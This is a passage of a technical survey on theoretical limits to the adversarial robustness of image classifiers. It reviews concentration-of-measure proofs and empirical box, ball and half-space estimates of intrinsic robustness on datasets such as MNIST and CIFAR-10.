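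together raise the adversarial risk to at least 1 − γ. Both shrink like 1/√n. The known families include the uniform distributions on the sphere, the ball and the cube, the Gaussian distribution, random rotations and random permutations. They also include every distribution whose coordinates are independent, if distance is the number of coordinates changed. Mahloujifar and colleagues remark that natural distributions seem more likely to belong to such a family than not.

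If the n coordinates of an input are independent, an inequality due to Michel Talagrand implies that changing b of them is enough to reach a set of probability α from all but a fraction exp(−b²/n)/α of inputs. For a classifier that mislabels 1% of images with 784 independent pixels, the set of mislabelled images has α = 0.01, and changing 85 pixels is enough to cause an error on 99% of images. With 150,528 independent values, changing fewer than 1% of them has the same effect. But an image with independent pixels looks like television static. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours, and the inequality does not cover such distributions.

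The 2018 theorem shows that adversarial examples exist but does not provide an efficient way to find them. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) gives polynomial-time attacks for inputs with independent coordinates, provided the classifier's risk is not negligibly small. A defender in that setting could not rely on adversarial examples being too hard to compute.

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody left it to future work to find out whether images are concentrated.

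### Bounded densities on the cube

None of the theorems about error regions applies to a perfect classifier, which has no error region. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) covers this case by using what amounts to the corrupted-instance definition.

Their main setting is the unit cube, which contains every image with values between 0 and 1. Each class has a density, or probability per unit volume. The cube's total volume is 1, so a class spread evenly over the whole cube has density 1, and a class spread evenly over a hundredth of the cube has density 100 there. Let U_c be the highest density that class c reaches anywhere. If the classifier assigns class c to no more than half of the cube, then a random input from class c is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within ℓ2 distance ε, with probability at least

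$$1-U_c\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

The paper prints 2π in the exponent, but its own isoperimetric inequality gives π, and so does the restatement by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues.

The proof starts from the part of the cube that the classifier does not label c. This part has volume at least 1/2, so its ε-expansion covers nearly the whole cube. Only the remaining points are safe from attack, and their total volume is at most exp(−πε²)/(2πε). Class c has density at most U_c, so the probability that one of its inputs is safe is at most U_c times that volume. The proof does not use the ground truth, so the theorem also covers classifiers that are always right.

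The guarantee is strong if classes are spread out. With U_c = 1, at least 99.3% of inputs are vulnerable at ε = 1, even though opposite corners of a 784-dimensional cube are 28 apart. But the guarantee at ε = 1 disappears once U_c reaches about 145. If a class were spread evenly over a smaller cube in which each of the 784 pixels is limited to half its range, its density would be 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶. The theorem would then guarantee nothing until ε was about 13. If the images lie on a surface of lower dimension than the cube, they occupy no volume and U_c is infinite. In that case, Shafahi and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to each pixel so that the data have some volume, then applying the theorem to the noisy images.

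The theorem is also much weaker for ℓ∞ attacks. Suppose each of ten classes is spread evenly over its own tenth of the cube, and the classifier also assigns a tenth of the cube to each class. A sharper version of the bound then guarantees that at least 94% of inputs are misclassified or vulnerable at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, but only 13% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Shafahi and colleagues note that some sets in the cube expand about as slowly under ℓ∞ as the bound permits, so the weaker guarantee is not just the result of a loose proof.

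Shafahi and colleagues also tested the common belief that high dimension itself causes adversarial examples. They replaced every pixel of each MNIST image with a b × b block of identical pixels, which multiplies the images' ℓ2 norms and the distances between them by b. They proved that the perturbation needed to defeat every possible classifier also grows by a factor of b, so the enlarged task is equally hard relative to the norms of its images. Extra pixels make a robust classifier harder to achieve only if they add variation. Networks trained in the ordinary way did become easier to attack on the enlarged images, but this must be a failure of training.

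To see the effect of image variation, Shafahi and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 with MNIST enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels. Both have ten classes and almost the same number of dimensions, but the CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to attack, even after adversarial training. They attribute this at least partly to a lower maximum robustness for CIFAR-10, whose images are more varied and so presumably have a lower U_c. That is plausible, but they compared only a few trained networks. Better training has since greatly increased robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the performance of a network from 2018 is weak evidence about what the best possible classifier could do.

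### Noise within a class

Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, derived a limit for each class separately. The assumption is a transport inequality due to Talagrand. Let P be the distribution of class k. For any other distribution Q, let W₂(Q, P) be the root-mean-square distance that probability has to travel to turn one into the other in the most economical way. The inequality requires

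$$W_2(Q,P)\ \le\ \sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)},$$

where KL is the relative entropy, a standard measure of how much Q differs from P. Dohmatob calls σ the natural noise level of the class. A Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ in every direction satisfies the inequality, as do uniform distributions on spheres and many others.

To get from transport to robustness, let B be the set of inputs that the classifier does not label k, and let Q be the class distribution restricted to B. Its relative entropy is the logarithm of 1/P(B), so Q must be close to P unless B is extremely improbable. The same reasoning applies to the distribution restricted to points farther than ε from B. Those two restricted distributions are at least ε apart, so they cannot both be close to P if ε is large, and the set of points far from B must have very low probability. If the classifier has error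 e on class k, its accuracy under attack is at most

$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{(\varepsilon-\varepsilon_0)^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big),\qquad \varepsilon_0=\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1/e)},$$

once ε exceeds ε₀. For an error of 1%, ε₀ is about 3σ. At ε = 5σ, the bound allows an accuracy of up to 14.5%, whereas the exact Gaussian formula allows only 0.4%. That is the price of covering more distributions.

For Gaussian and similar classes, distance here is the ordinary ℓ2 distance. Dohmatob also announces an ℓ∞ version in which the critical budget is smaller by a factor of √n. That version cannot hold for every classifier. One counterexample is a standard Gaussian class in 784 dimensions with a classifier that errs only when the first coordinate exceeds 2.33. The critical budget would be about 0.11 per coordinate, but an attacker with twice that budget can shift the first coordinate by only 0.22, which raises the classifier's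 error from 1% to less than 2%.

### Images made by a generator

Nobody has a formula for the distribution of photographs, but researchers can build networks that generate images resembling them. Such a generator turns a list of random numbers, called a latent vector, into an image. The latent vector usually has a Gaussian distribution, for which the concentration function is known exactly. If the generator is smooth, so that a small change in the latent vector changes the image only a little, concentration carries over from latent vectors to images.

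Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, made this argument with the prediction-change definition. The classifier's answers on generated images divide the latent space into regions, one for each label. If no region has probability above 1/2, then everything outside a given region has probability at least 1/2, so most latent vectors are only a short step from a different label. Suppose a latent step of length t changes the image by at most Lt. Then the share of generated images whose label an attacker can change with a perturbation of size η or less is at least

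$$1-\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\;e^{-(\eta/L)^2/2}.$$

At η = 2L this is 83%. Whether 2L is a small perturbation depends on the length of a typical image. If the generator preserves typical lengths and has d latent numbers, that length is about √d, so the limits are severe when d is large and L is small. The result also covers perfect classifiers, because it doesn't depend on whether the classifier is correct.

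The limit also applies to human vision. If a very smooth generator with a high-dimensional latent space produced the distribution of natural images, tiny changes to most images would alter how a person classifies them. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if human vision is robust to small perturbations, no such generator can describe natural images. The proof is therefore a reason to doubt its assumption about the generator, at least when the resulting limit is far below human performance.

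Their numerical limits were not that severe. They trained generators with 100 latent numbers on SVHN and CIFAR-10 and estimated the generators' smoothness. For at least a quarter of SVHN images, there must be a perturbation that changes the classifier's answer and is no longer than 0.36 times the average image length. The measured figure for the most robust network they tested was 0.014. For CIFAR-10 the limit was 0.10, and the measured figure for an adversarially trained network was 0.002. A uniformly mid-grey CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 length of 27.7, so a tenth of its length is about 2.8, more than five times the ℓ2 budget that the benchmarks use. The limit therefore doesn't prevent a classifier from being far more robust at benchmark budgets than any in use.

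Most of the gap between the theoretical limit and the measured robustness comes from translating latent distances into image distances. For the best SVHN networks, the limit was about two and a half times the measured value in the latent space but more than ten times in the image space, even for attacks confined to generated images. L describes the generator's worst-case sensitivity, and most latent steps change the image by much less.

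A single smooth generator also handles separate classes poorly. To move continuously from a 3 to an 8, it must either pass through images that are neither or change very abruptly. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, avoided this problem by using a conditional generator, which is in effect a separate generator for each class. On MNIST, they estimated L at 27 for a single generator, while most of their estimates for individual digits with the conditional generator were between about 8 and 10. With L at 27, the simple form of Fawzi and colleagues' bound guarantees nothing for ℓ2 budgets below 3.

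Zhang and colleagues returned to the error-region definition and proved that

$$\mathrm{AdvRisk}_\varepsilon(f)\ \ge\ \sum_i p_i\,\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(r_i)+\frac{\varepsilon}{L_i}\Big)-\delta.$$

Here p_i is the share of class i, r_i is the classifier's risk on that class, L_i is the sensitivity of its generator, and δ is the probability that a latent vector falls where the generator is more sensitive than L_i. This is the Gaussian formula applied class by class, with the budget divided by L_i.

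Zhang and colleagues computed limits for generated digits and for ten generated ImageNet classes reduced to 32 × 32 pixels. They then trained robust classifiers on the generated images and attacked the classifiers with projected gradient descent. The table gives their limits and the best robust accuracy among the classifiers.

| Generated images | Risk floor α | ℓ2 budget | Computed limit | Best trained classifier |
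|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5% | 1 | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| MNIST | 1.5% | 2 | 97.8% | 83.5% |
| MNIST | 1.5% | 3 | 97.2% | 58.9% |
| ImageNet, ten classes | 15% | 1 | 83.5% | 68.5% |
| ImageNet, ten classes | 15% | 2 | 81.8% | 49.1% |
| ImageNet, ten classes | 15% | 3 | 80.0% | 27.8% |

The limits are barely below 1 − α, the ceiling set by ordinary mistakes alone. With a budget of 3, concentration accounts for about 1 of the roughly 40 points that the trained classifiers lose on the digits, and about 5 of the roughly 55 points they lose on the ImageNet classes.

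The true limits may be even higher. Zhang and colleagues estimated L by sampling random latent steps and keeping the largest change, which tends to miss the steepest directions and so underestimate L. A larger L would weaken the attacker and raise the limit. The figures in the table also match the version of the theorem that covers only classifiers with risk at least α in every class. Other imperfect classifiers make all their errors in one or two classes, and Zhang and colleagues' proof shows that concentrating errors this way lowers the bound on adversarial risk.

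They also looked for evidence that such robust classifiers exist for the generated images, since a bound that allows them does not show that they exist. Correcting all of a trained classifier's mistakes on images that the generator cannot produce keeps it in the imperfect family, so the corrected classifier's robustness is a lower bound on the intrinsic robustness. An attacker can now succeed only by reaching another generated image. In the experiments, the corrected classifier was much more robust than the original and, for the ImageNet classes, close to the computed limit. But searching for adversarial examples only among generated images is difficult and can miss ones that exist, so the measured values may be too high.

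One objection to all these figures is that generated images are not photographs. Fawzi and colleagues partly answer it by showing that if the generated and real distributions are within an average transport distance of δ′, the limit on the average perturbation needed for real images is looser by only δ′. For this to be useful at a benchmark budget of 0.5, a typical photograph would have to be much closer than 0.5 to its generated counterpart. A generator can produce convincing pictures of horses without matching particular photographs that closely. The published limits for SVHN and CIFAR-10 instead use the version of the theorem that assumes the generator reproduces the real distribution exactly.

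### What the proofs assume about real images

Each proof replaces the unknown distribution of photographs with a property that makes the mathematics work.

| Proof | Definition of a successful attack | Property assumed | Covers perfect classifiers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | Error region | Inputs uniform on a sphere | No |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2018 | Error region | Concentrated distribution | No |
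| Shafahi and colleagues | Corrupted instance | Density of each class not too high | Yes |
| Dohmatob | Corrupted instance | Transport inequality with small σ in each class | No |
| Fawzi and colleagues | Prediction change | One smooth generator with Gaussian latent vectors | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | Error region | A smooth generator for each class | No |

Nobody has shown that photographs have any of these properties strongly enough for the limits to rule out a robust classifier at benchmark budgets. Photographs do not lie evenly on a sphere, and their pixels are not independent, so the standard examples of concentrated distributions do not include them. They could still be concentrated for some other reason, but that would need its own proof. The transport inequality may well hold for a class of images with some value of σ, but σ must be at least the standard deviation in the direction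 in which the class varies most. For images that vary a lot in overall brightness, for example, that could make the critical budget much larger than 0.5.

The density assumption has attracted the most direct criticism. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) points out that the natural images of a class may be a tiny fraction of the region of inputs that a network assigns to that class. If those images all lie far from the region's boundary, it doesn't matter that most of the region's volume is near it. Measurements by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues give this some support, since real image classes occupy a rapidly shrinking share of the cube as resolution increases.

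If a premise of the impossibility proof is false, the proof fails, but that does not show that a robust classifier exists. The equality between intrinsic robustness and 1 − h is more informative because it can be used to prove that a robust classifier exists as well as to rule one out. Anyone who finds a region with probability at least α and a small ε-expansion has shown that a robust imperfect classifier exists, even if nobody knows how to train it. Mahloujifar and colleagues therefore began to search for such regions in the image datasets.

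## Estimating concentration from image datasets with boxes and balls

Finding a region with probability at least α and a small ε-expansion is difficult for two reasons. First, a dataset such as CIFAR-10 contains only samples from the distribution of photographs, so nobody can compute a region's exact probability. Second, there are infinitely many regions, so a computer can't check them all. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of how training data affect robustness, credits Mahloujifar and colleagues with the first method for estimating a dataset's concentration from samples. Gilmer and colleagues had already measured one half-space on MNIST, but they had no theory of when such a measurement approaches the true concentration function.

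### Working from samples

Given m sampled images, write μ̂(E) for the fraction of them that lie in a region E. Mahloujifar and colleagues replace the unknown μ with μ̂ and search only a limited collection of regions, G:

$$\hat h_G(\alpha,\varepsilon)=\min_{E\in G}\ \hat\mu(E_\varepsilon)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat\mu(E)\ge\alpha.$$

Without the limit, the answer would be meaningless, because E could be a set of single points. Suppose α is 5% and E consists of 5% of the sampled images. If no other sampled image lies within ε of them, the ε-expansion of E still contains only 5% of the sample, which looks like perfect robustness. But a new photograph will almost never exactly match one of these points, so the true probability of E is close to zero. Gilmer and colleagues gave the same reason for not building an error region from individual test images.

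A complexity penalty measures how badly a collection can mislead in this way. It is a function φ(m, δ) that satisfies, for every distribution μ,

$$\Pr\big[\text{some }E\in G\text{ has }|\mu(E)-\hat\mu(E)|\ge\delta\big]\ \le\ \varphi(m,\delta).$$

For a single region chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives φ = 2exp(−2mδ²). With 30,000 images and δ = 0.02, that is less than one in ten billion. The penalty for a collection of N regions is at most N times as large. This bound is still small for a million regions, but for a hundred billion it exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. Boxes and balls form infinite collections, so their penalties depend instead on the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the regions in a collection can split in every possible way.

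The estimate uses the probabilities of both E and its expansion, so both G and the collection of its expansions need small penalties. If they have them, then with high probability

$$\hat h_G(\alpha-\delta,\varepsilon)-\delta\ \le\ h_G(\alpha,\varepsilon)\ \le\ \hat h_G(\alpha+\delta,\varepsilon)+\delta,$$

where h_G is the concentration function restricted to regions in G. To reach the unrestricted function h, Mahloujifar and colleagues let the collection grow with the sample. For the ℓ∞ norm, G contains every region that remains after removing T boxes from image space. More boxes can trace the outline of any region more closely, but they also make overfitting easier. The theorem balances the two effects: with T⁴ samples for T boxes, the estimate converges to h with probability 1 as T increases.

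The theorem gives no rate of convergence. Its schedule for increasing the number of boxes with the sample size allows 13 boxes for 30,000 images, and 100 boxes would need 100 million images. In *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) estimate that an error of δ requires on the order of nT log(n) log(T)/δ² samples, where n is the number of values per image and T is the number of boxes. For CIFAR-10 with 10 boxes and an error of one percentage point, this is more than 5 billion images, ignoring a constant factor.

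The published estimates therefore use a simpler safeguard. Researchers search for a region using one part of the dataset, then measure it on images not used in the search. Because the region is fixed before it is measured, Hoeffding's inequality for a single region applies, however complex the collection it came from. A reviewer of Mahloujifar and colleagues' paper pointed this out. The authors agreed but said the theory had still helped them choose a collection simple enough to limit the gap between the two parts of the data.

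### Why not let a neural network draw the region?

A neural network can describe far more varied regions than a few boxes can, but using one for the search is a problem because the expansions of those regions can be much more complex than the regions themselves.

A simple collection of sets can become complex when each set is expanded by ε. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) proves this with a short construction. It starts with three images so far apart that no point lies within ε of two of them. For each of the eight ways to select some, all or none of the images, it forms a set by taking one new point within ε of each selected image, never using a point twice. These sets don't overlap, so the collection has a VC dimension of at most 1, about as simple as a collection can be. But once expanded by ε, each set contains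 exactly the images selected for it, so the expansions split the three images in all eight ways. The construction works for any number of images, so the expansions can be arbitrarily complex.

Trained networks show a milder form of the same problem. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) reports that adversarial training can bring robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images to nearly 100%, while robust accuracy on test images is only 47%. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2018) had already given a theoretical reason to expect such a gap. It studies networks whose weights have bounded size and compares their Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a collection of functions can fit random labels, with and without an attacker. An upper bound on the complexity grows only with the logarithm of the number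 of input values when there is no attacker, but the complexity itself grows at least as fast as the square root of that number when there is one. For CIFAR-10's 3,072 input values, the logarithm is about 8 and the square root is about 55.

In 2019 nobody had an upper bound on this complexity for deep networks under attack. Xiao and colleagues have since proved the first one, so regions defined by networks can now be analyzed theoretically. But their bound contains the product of the sizes of all the network's weight matrices, divided by the square root of the number of samples. If ten layers have matrices of size 10 each, the product is ten billion, and reducing the quotient to 0.01 would take 10²⁴ images.

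Networks also have a practical disadvantage, because measuring how far a network's region expands requires attacking the network, and an attack can miss adversarial examples. The region then looks more robust than it is, which is a serious error in a search for robust regions. With boxes and balls, a short calculation determines whether an image lies within ε of the region.

### Boxes for the ℓ∞ norm

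A box in image space sets a minimum and maximum value for every pixel and colour, and an image lies inside if all its values are within their ranges. Boxes suit the ℓ∞ norm because an ℓ∞ attacker can change every value independently by up to ε, so growing a box by ε widens each range by ε at both ends.

The algorithm tries to put the error region where images are rare. *NeurIPS 2019 Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019), a blog post from the research group, and the conference poster describe the steps:

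1. For each image, compute the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour. A short distance means that the image lies in a dense part of the dataset. Sort the images from densest to sparsest.
2. Take the densest share q of the images and divide them into T clusters with k-means, a standard method that groups points around T moving centres.
3. Draw a box around each cluster.
4. Widen every box by ε. Everything outside all the widened boxes is the error region E.
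5. Repeat with other values of T and q, and keep the best region found.

Step 4 protects the images in the original boxes. Such an image would have to change by at least ε in some value to leave its widened box, so an attacker with a budget slightly below ε cannot push it into E. Only images outside the original boxes can be vulnerable, and some of those may be safe too, for example if they lie in a narrow gap that closes when the boxes on either side are widened.

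In the toy example on the slides by Mahloujifar and colleagues, E holds 1% of the points and its expansion holds 24% at ε = 1. The extra 23% lie in the layers between the original boxes and the widened ones. A region is good when those layers are nearly empty, so the algorithm searches for dense clusters with sparse surroundings.

### Balls for the ℓ2 norm

For the ℓ2 norm, the error region is a union of balls. Expanding a ball of radius r by ε gives a ball of radius r + ε with the same centre, so the newly vulnerable images are those in the shell between the two surfaces.

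The algorithm places the balls greedily. At each step it compares possible centres and radii and picks a ball that captures images while leaving few others in its shell. It stops when the balls together hold the required share α. Because it never revisits an earlier choice, it can miss a better arrangement of the same number of balls.

Gilmer and colleagues found their half-space on MNIST with a much simpler search, which used only the direction in which the images vary most. The choice of direction greatly affects the distance. A half-space facing a direction in which MNIST hardly varies contained only 0.01% of the images, but its average distance from an image was 0.084, compared with 6.59 for the half-space they chose.

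Their figure of 6.59 is an average distance, while the ball search minimises the number of images within a given budget, and one cannot be converted into the other. The ball region for MNIST at a budget of 4.74 leaves about 90% of images out of the attacker's reach, so its average distance must be at least 4.3, but it could be above or below 6.59. An average can also hide a large minority of images close to the boundary, which the ball search counts. Both searches found regions in MNIST far more robust than an ordinary network's error region, whose average distance was 1.3.

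### Results

The table shows the regions that Mahloujifar and colleagues found with α set to 1% for MNIST and 5% for the other datasets, roughly the error rates of good classifiers at the time. Each percentage in the table is a share of images that the search did not use. Prescott and colleagues reprint the ℓ∞ results in full.

| Dataset | Norm and budget | Region | Region after growing by ε |
|---|---|---|---|
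| MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.1 | 1.23% | 3.64% |
| MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.3 | 1.15% | 7.24% |
| MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.4 | 1.21% | 9.92% |
| Fashion-MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.3 | 6.13% | 17.46% |
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 0.01 | 8.83% | 10.17% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 5.72% | 8.13% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 6.05% | 13.66% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 5.94% | 18.13% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 16/255 | 5.28% | 28.83% |
| MNIST | ℓ2, 3.16 | 1.02% | 4.15% |
| MNIST | ℓ2, 4.74 | 1.07% | 10.09% |
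| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.4905 | 5.14% | 5.83% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.9810 | 5.12% | 6.56% |

At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, a region holding 5.94% of the images grows to cover 18.13%. If CIFAR-10 were concentrated in the way the impossibility proofs require, every region of that size would grow to cover nearly all the images. Sampling error is too small to matter, because even with only 10,000 test images, the standard error of the 18.13% would be about 0.4 points.

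The regions hold more than the required share of unseen images, most noticeably on SVHN, where the target was 5% and the result was 8.83%. This is probably because the boxes fit the images they were drawn around too closely and leave out more of the new ones. This mild overfitting doesn't invalidate the result, because an imperfect classifier is defined only as having a risk of at least α.

Under the ℓ2 norm, the CIFAR-10 regions barely grow. Expanding them by 0.9810 adds less than 1.5 percentage points. One reviewer compared this with the best network of the time with a proof of robustness, which left 64% of images without a guaranteed correct answer at the same perturbation size.

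Comparing a region with a trained network is fair only if both have about the same error rate without an attack. Mahloujifar and colleagues therefore repeated the search with α matched to the error rates of three published classifiers. Two are the adversarially trained networks of Madry, Makelov and colleagues, from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). The third is the MNIST model of Schott and colleagues, from *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018). It learns a separate model of what each digit looks like and uses these models to classify images.

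| Dataset and budget | Trained classifier | Its risk | Its error under attack | Matched region | Region after growing by ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | Madry and colleagues | 12.70% | 52.96% | 14.22% | 29.21% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.3 | Madry and colleagues | 1.20% | 10.70% | 1.35% | 8.28% |
| MNIST, ℓ2, 1.5 | Schott and colleagues | 1.00% | 20.00% | 1.08% | 2.12% |

On CIFAR-10, the attack adds 40 points to the network's error, while the region gains 15 points. So even if no better region existed, concentration would explain well under half of the network's vulnerability. Madry and colleagues' paper reports an error of 54.2% after 20 steps of projected gradient descent, slightly higher than the 52.96% in the comparison. The best networks have since cut the error at this budget to about 25%.

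The ℓ∞ result on MNIST is much less decisive. The region gains 6.9 points and the network loses 9.5, so on these figures alone concentration could account for most of the network's loss. But MNIST is an odd test case for this norm because most of its pixels are nearly black or nearly white. As a reviewer noted, a classifier can therefore round every pixel to 0 or 1 first. This removes most of the attack's effect, since an attacker with a budget of 0.3 can't move a pixel that starts below 0.2 or above 0.8 past 0.5.

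Later networks have done better than the region. *CTBENCH* (2024), a comparison of training methods for provable robustness, includes an ordinary adversarially trained network with 99.43% clean accuracy and 93.83% accuracy under attack at 0.3. Its error under attack is therefore 6.17%, compared with 8.28% for the matched region and 7.24% for the region found with α = 1%. The network may have adversarial examples that the attack missed. It also misclassifies fewer than 1% of clean images, so it falls outside the family of imperfect classifiers for which Mahloujifar and colleagues made these estimates.

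For ℓ2 attacks on MNIST, the gap is wide again, at 20% for the model and 2.12% for the region. The largest budget in the first table, 4.74, needs more caution because Madry and colleagues published MNIST digits altered by an ℓ2 distance of 4.5 and remarked that even a person could be confused by them. At that size, an attacker can sometimes change the true digit, and under the error-region definition, the classifier should then change its answer too.

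### The direction of the bound

Because h is a minimum over all regions with probability at least α, any such region E that a search finds has an expansion at least as large:

$$\mu(E_\varepsilon)\ \ge\ h(\mu,\alpha,\varepsilon)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathrm{Rob}_\varepsilon(F_\alpha,c)=1-h(\mu,\alpha,\varepsilon)\ \ge\ 1-\mu(E_\varepsilon).$$

For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this puts intrinsic robustness at 81.87% or more, up to sampling error. A better search can only raise this lower bound. An upper bound would require a proof that every region expands by at least some amount, which no search through examples can provide.

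This bound is easy to read in the wrong direction, and the paper's subtitle, "Fundamental Limits on Intrinsic Robustness", makes that more likely. The slides also list 18.1% as a "lower bound on adversarial risk", which would be true only if the search had found the best possible region. The CIFAR-10 expansion of 28.83% at 16/255 shows that some classifier with 6% error is at least 71% robust, but one reviewer took it to mean that no such classifier could be more than 71% robust. Prescott and colleagues correctly describe such figures as upper bounds on the concentration function, and they later used half-spaces to lower the 18.13% to about 6.3%.

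The classifier that attains the floor errs exactly on E. Building it requires knowing the ground truth, and anyone who knew the ground truth would use that as the classifier instead. Prescott and colleagues say that without the ground truth, such a classifier may or may not be learnable.

The construction shows that an error rate of about 6% is not enough by itself to make a CIFAR-10 classifier as vulnerable as the networks of 2019 were, but it leaves other explanations of adversarial examples open. One reviewer wrote that robustness could still be impossible for reasons other than concentration. Another pointed out that the search can put the errors anywhere, and suggested that the gap might shrink if the search considered only regions where a trained classifier could plausibly go wrong. The box search puts the errors on images unlike any of the dense clusters, and a network's mistakes may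 not fall there.

How far the floor lies below the true value depends on the search. Prescott and colleagues tested the box algorithm on the standard Gaussian in 784 dimensions, whose concentration function they could calculate. With α = 5% and an ℓ∞ budget of 1, the best possible region grows to 25.95%, while the region the algorithm found grew to 89.75%. With α = 50%, the best possible region grows to 84.13%, while every region the algorithm found grew to 100%.

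This failure comes from how the algorithm places its boxes, not from the use of boxes itself. The best error region in this test is a half-space that limits a single coordinate, which is what remains after removing one box bounded on only one side. But the algorithm draws its boxes around clusters of data, so every box has a wall close to the data in all 784 coordinates, and an attacker needs to cross only one of them. A box centred on the Gaussian must extend about 4 standard deviations each way in every coordinate to hold 95% of the points. Moving all its walls inwards by 1 standard deviation leaves 11% of the points inside, so the error region grows to 89%, almost exactly what the algorithm found.

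## Estimating concentration with half-spaces

Prescott and colleagues avoided the extra walls by searching only half-spaces. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) explains that half-spaces grow the least for Gaussian data, just as discs do for ordinary area in the plane. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) adds that any set growing almost as slowly as possible must be close to a half-space, so searching more complicated shapes would not help on Gaussian data. Half-spaces also worked well on images, even though images are not Gaussian.

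### Extending the Gaussian inequality

The classical inequality assumes that the data vary equally in every direction and that the attacker has an ℓ2 budget. Real pixels are correlated, and the most common benchmark norm is ℓ∞. Prescott and colleagues extended the inequality to a Gaussian with any covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. Their version also covers every ℓp norm with p at least 2. The ℓp norm of a change δ is

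$$\|\delta\|_p=\Big(\sum_i|\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p},$$

which is straight-line length at p = 2 and approaches the largest single change, the ℓ∞ norm, as p grows. The extended inequality is

$$\mu(E_\varepsilon)\ \ge\ \Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(\mu(E))+\frac{\varepsilon}{\|\Sigma^{1/2}\|_p}\Big).$$

Here Σ^{1/2} is the matrix that turns standard Gaussian data into data with covariance Σ, and its norm is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. A given budget has less effect when the data vary more.

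The proof starts with the standard Gaussian. When p is at least 2, a vector's ℓp norm is never larger than its ℓ2 norm, so the ℓp expansion of a region contains its ℓ2 expansion of the same radius. The classical inequality's lower bound on the probability of the ℓ2 expansion therefore also holds for the ℓp expansion. For a general Gaussian, the proof changes coordinates to make the distribution standard. A step of ℓp length ε/‖Σ^{1/2}‖_p in the new coordinates is a change of at most ε in the old ones.

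Prescott and colleagues prove that half-spaces attain this bound in two cases. For the standard Gaussian with p above 2, the best half-space constrains a single coordinate. For any Gaussian with p = 2, the best half-space has a boundary perpendicular to the direction in which the data vary most. They leave the other cases open.

For ℓ∞, a small change to the proof gives the exact answer for every Gaussian. Let σ_max be the largest standard deviation of any one coordinate. In the new coordinates, a straight-line step of length r changes each original coordinate by at most rσ_max, so an ℓ∞ attacker can make any step up to length ε/σ_max. The classical inequality then gives a lower bound, and a half-space that limits the most variable coordinate attains it:

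$$h(\mu,\alpha,\varepsilon)=\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)+\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma_{\max}}\Big).$$

This formula does not include the number of pixels or the correlations between them. If the most variable colour value has a standard deviation of 0.25, the best region with 5% of the probability grows to only 6.4% at the CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255.

### Why half-spaces are easy to work with

A half-space is the set of points x with w·x + b ≤ 0, where w is a direction of ℓ2 length 1 and b sets the position of the boundary. For a point outside it, the ℓp distance to the half-space is

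$$\frac{w\cdot x+b}{\|w\|_q},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

For ℓ2 attacks q is also 2, so the denominator is 1. For ℓ∞ attacks q is 1, and the denominator is the sum of the absolute weights, because the attacker can move every colour value by the full ε in whichever direction lowers w·x, reducing it by ε‖w‖₁ in total. Growing a half-space by ε therefore shifts its boundary, producing another half-space. One weighted sum per image is enough to determine whether an attacker can move that image into the original half-space.

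The choice of direction matters a great deal under ℓ∞. If all the weight is on one of CIFAR-10's 3,072 colour values, ‖w‖₁ is 1, and a budget of 8/255 shifts the boundary by 0.03. If the weight is spread evenly, so that w measures overall brightness, ‖w‖₁ is about 55 and the boundary shifts by 1.74. For the second direction to be as good, the images would have to vary 55 times as much along it as they do in a single colour value, which could happen only if all the values rose and fell together perfectly.

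Half-spaces also need fewer samples than boxes. Their VC dimension is n + 1, and Prescott and colleagues show that an error of δ requires on the order of n log(n)/δ² images. For CIFAR-10 and an error of one percentage point, that is about 250 million images, ignoring a constant factor, compared with more than 5 billion for ten boxes. In practice the method needs far less data than this. On the 784-dimensional Gaussian, it came within one percentage point of the true value with about 1,000 samples.

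Half-spaces are a limited collection of sets, so the half-space estimate, unlike the box estimate, is guaranteed to converge to the true concentration function only for certain distributions, such as the standard Gaussian.

### The search algorithm

The algorithm looks for a direction in which the images vary a lot but whose weights have a small norm ‖w‖_q:

1. Split the dataset in half at random, and use one half for the search.
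2. Compute the principal components of that half. These are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them.
3. For each component, raise the size of every entry to a power, keep its sign, and rescale the result to length 1. Repeat with several powers.
4. For each resulting direction, set b from the α-quantile of the images' positions along it, so that a share α of them lies in the half-space.
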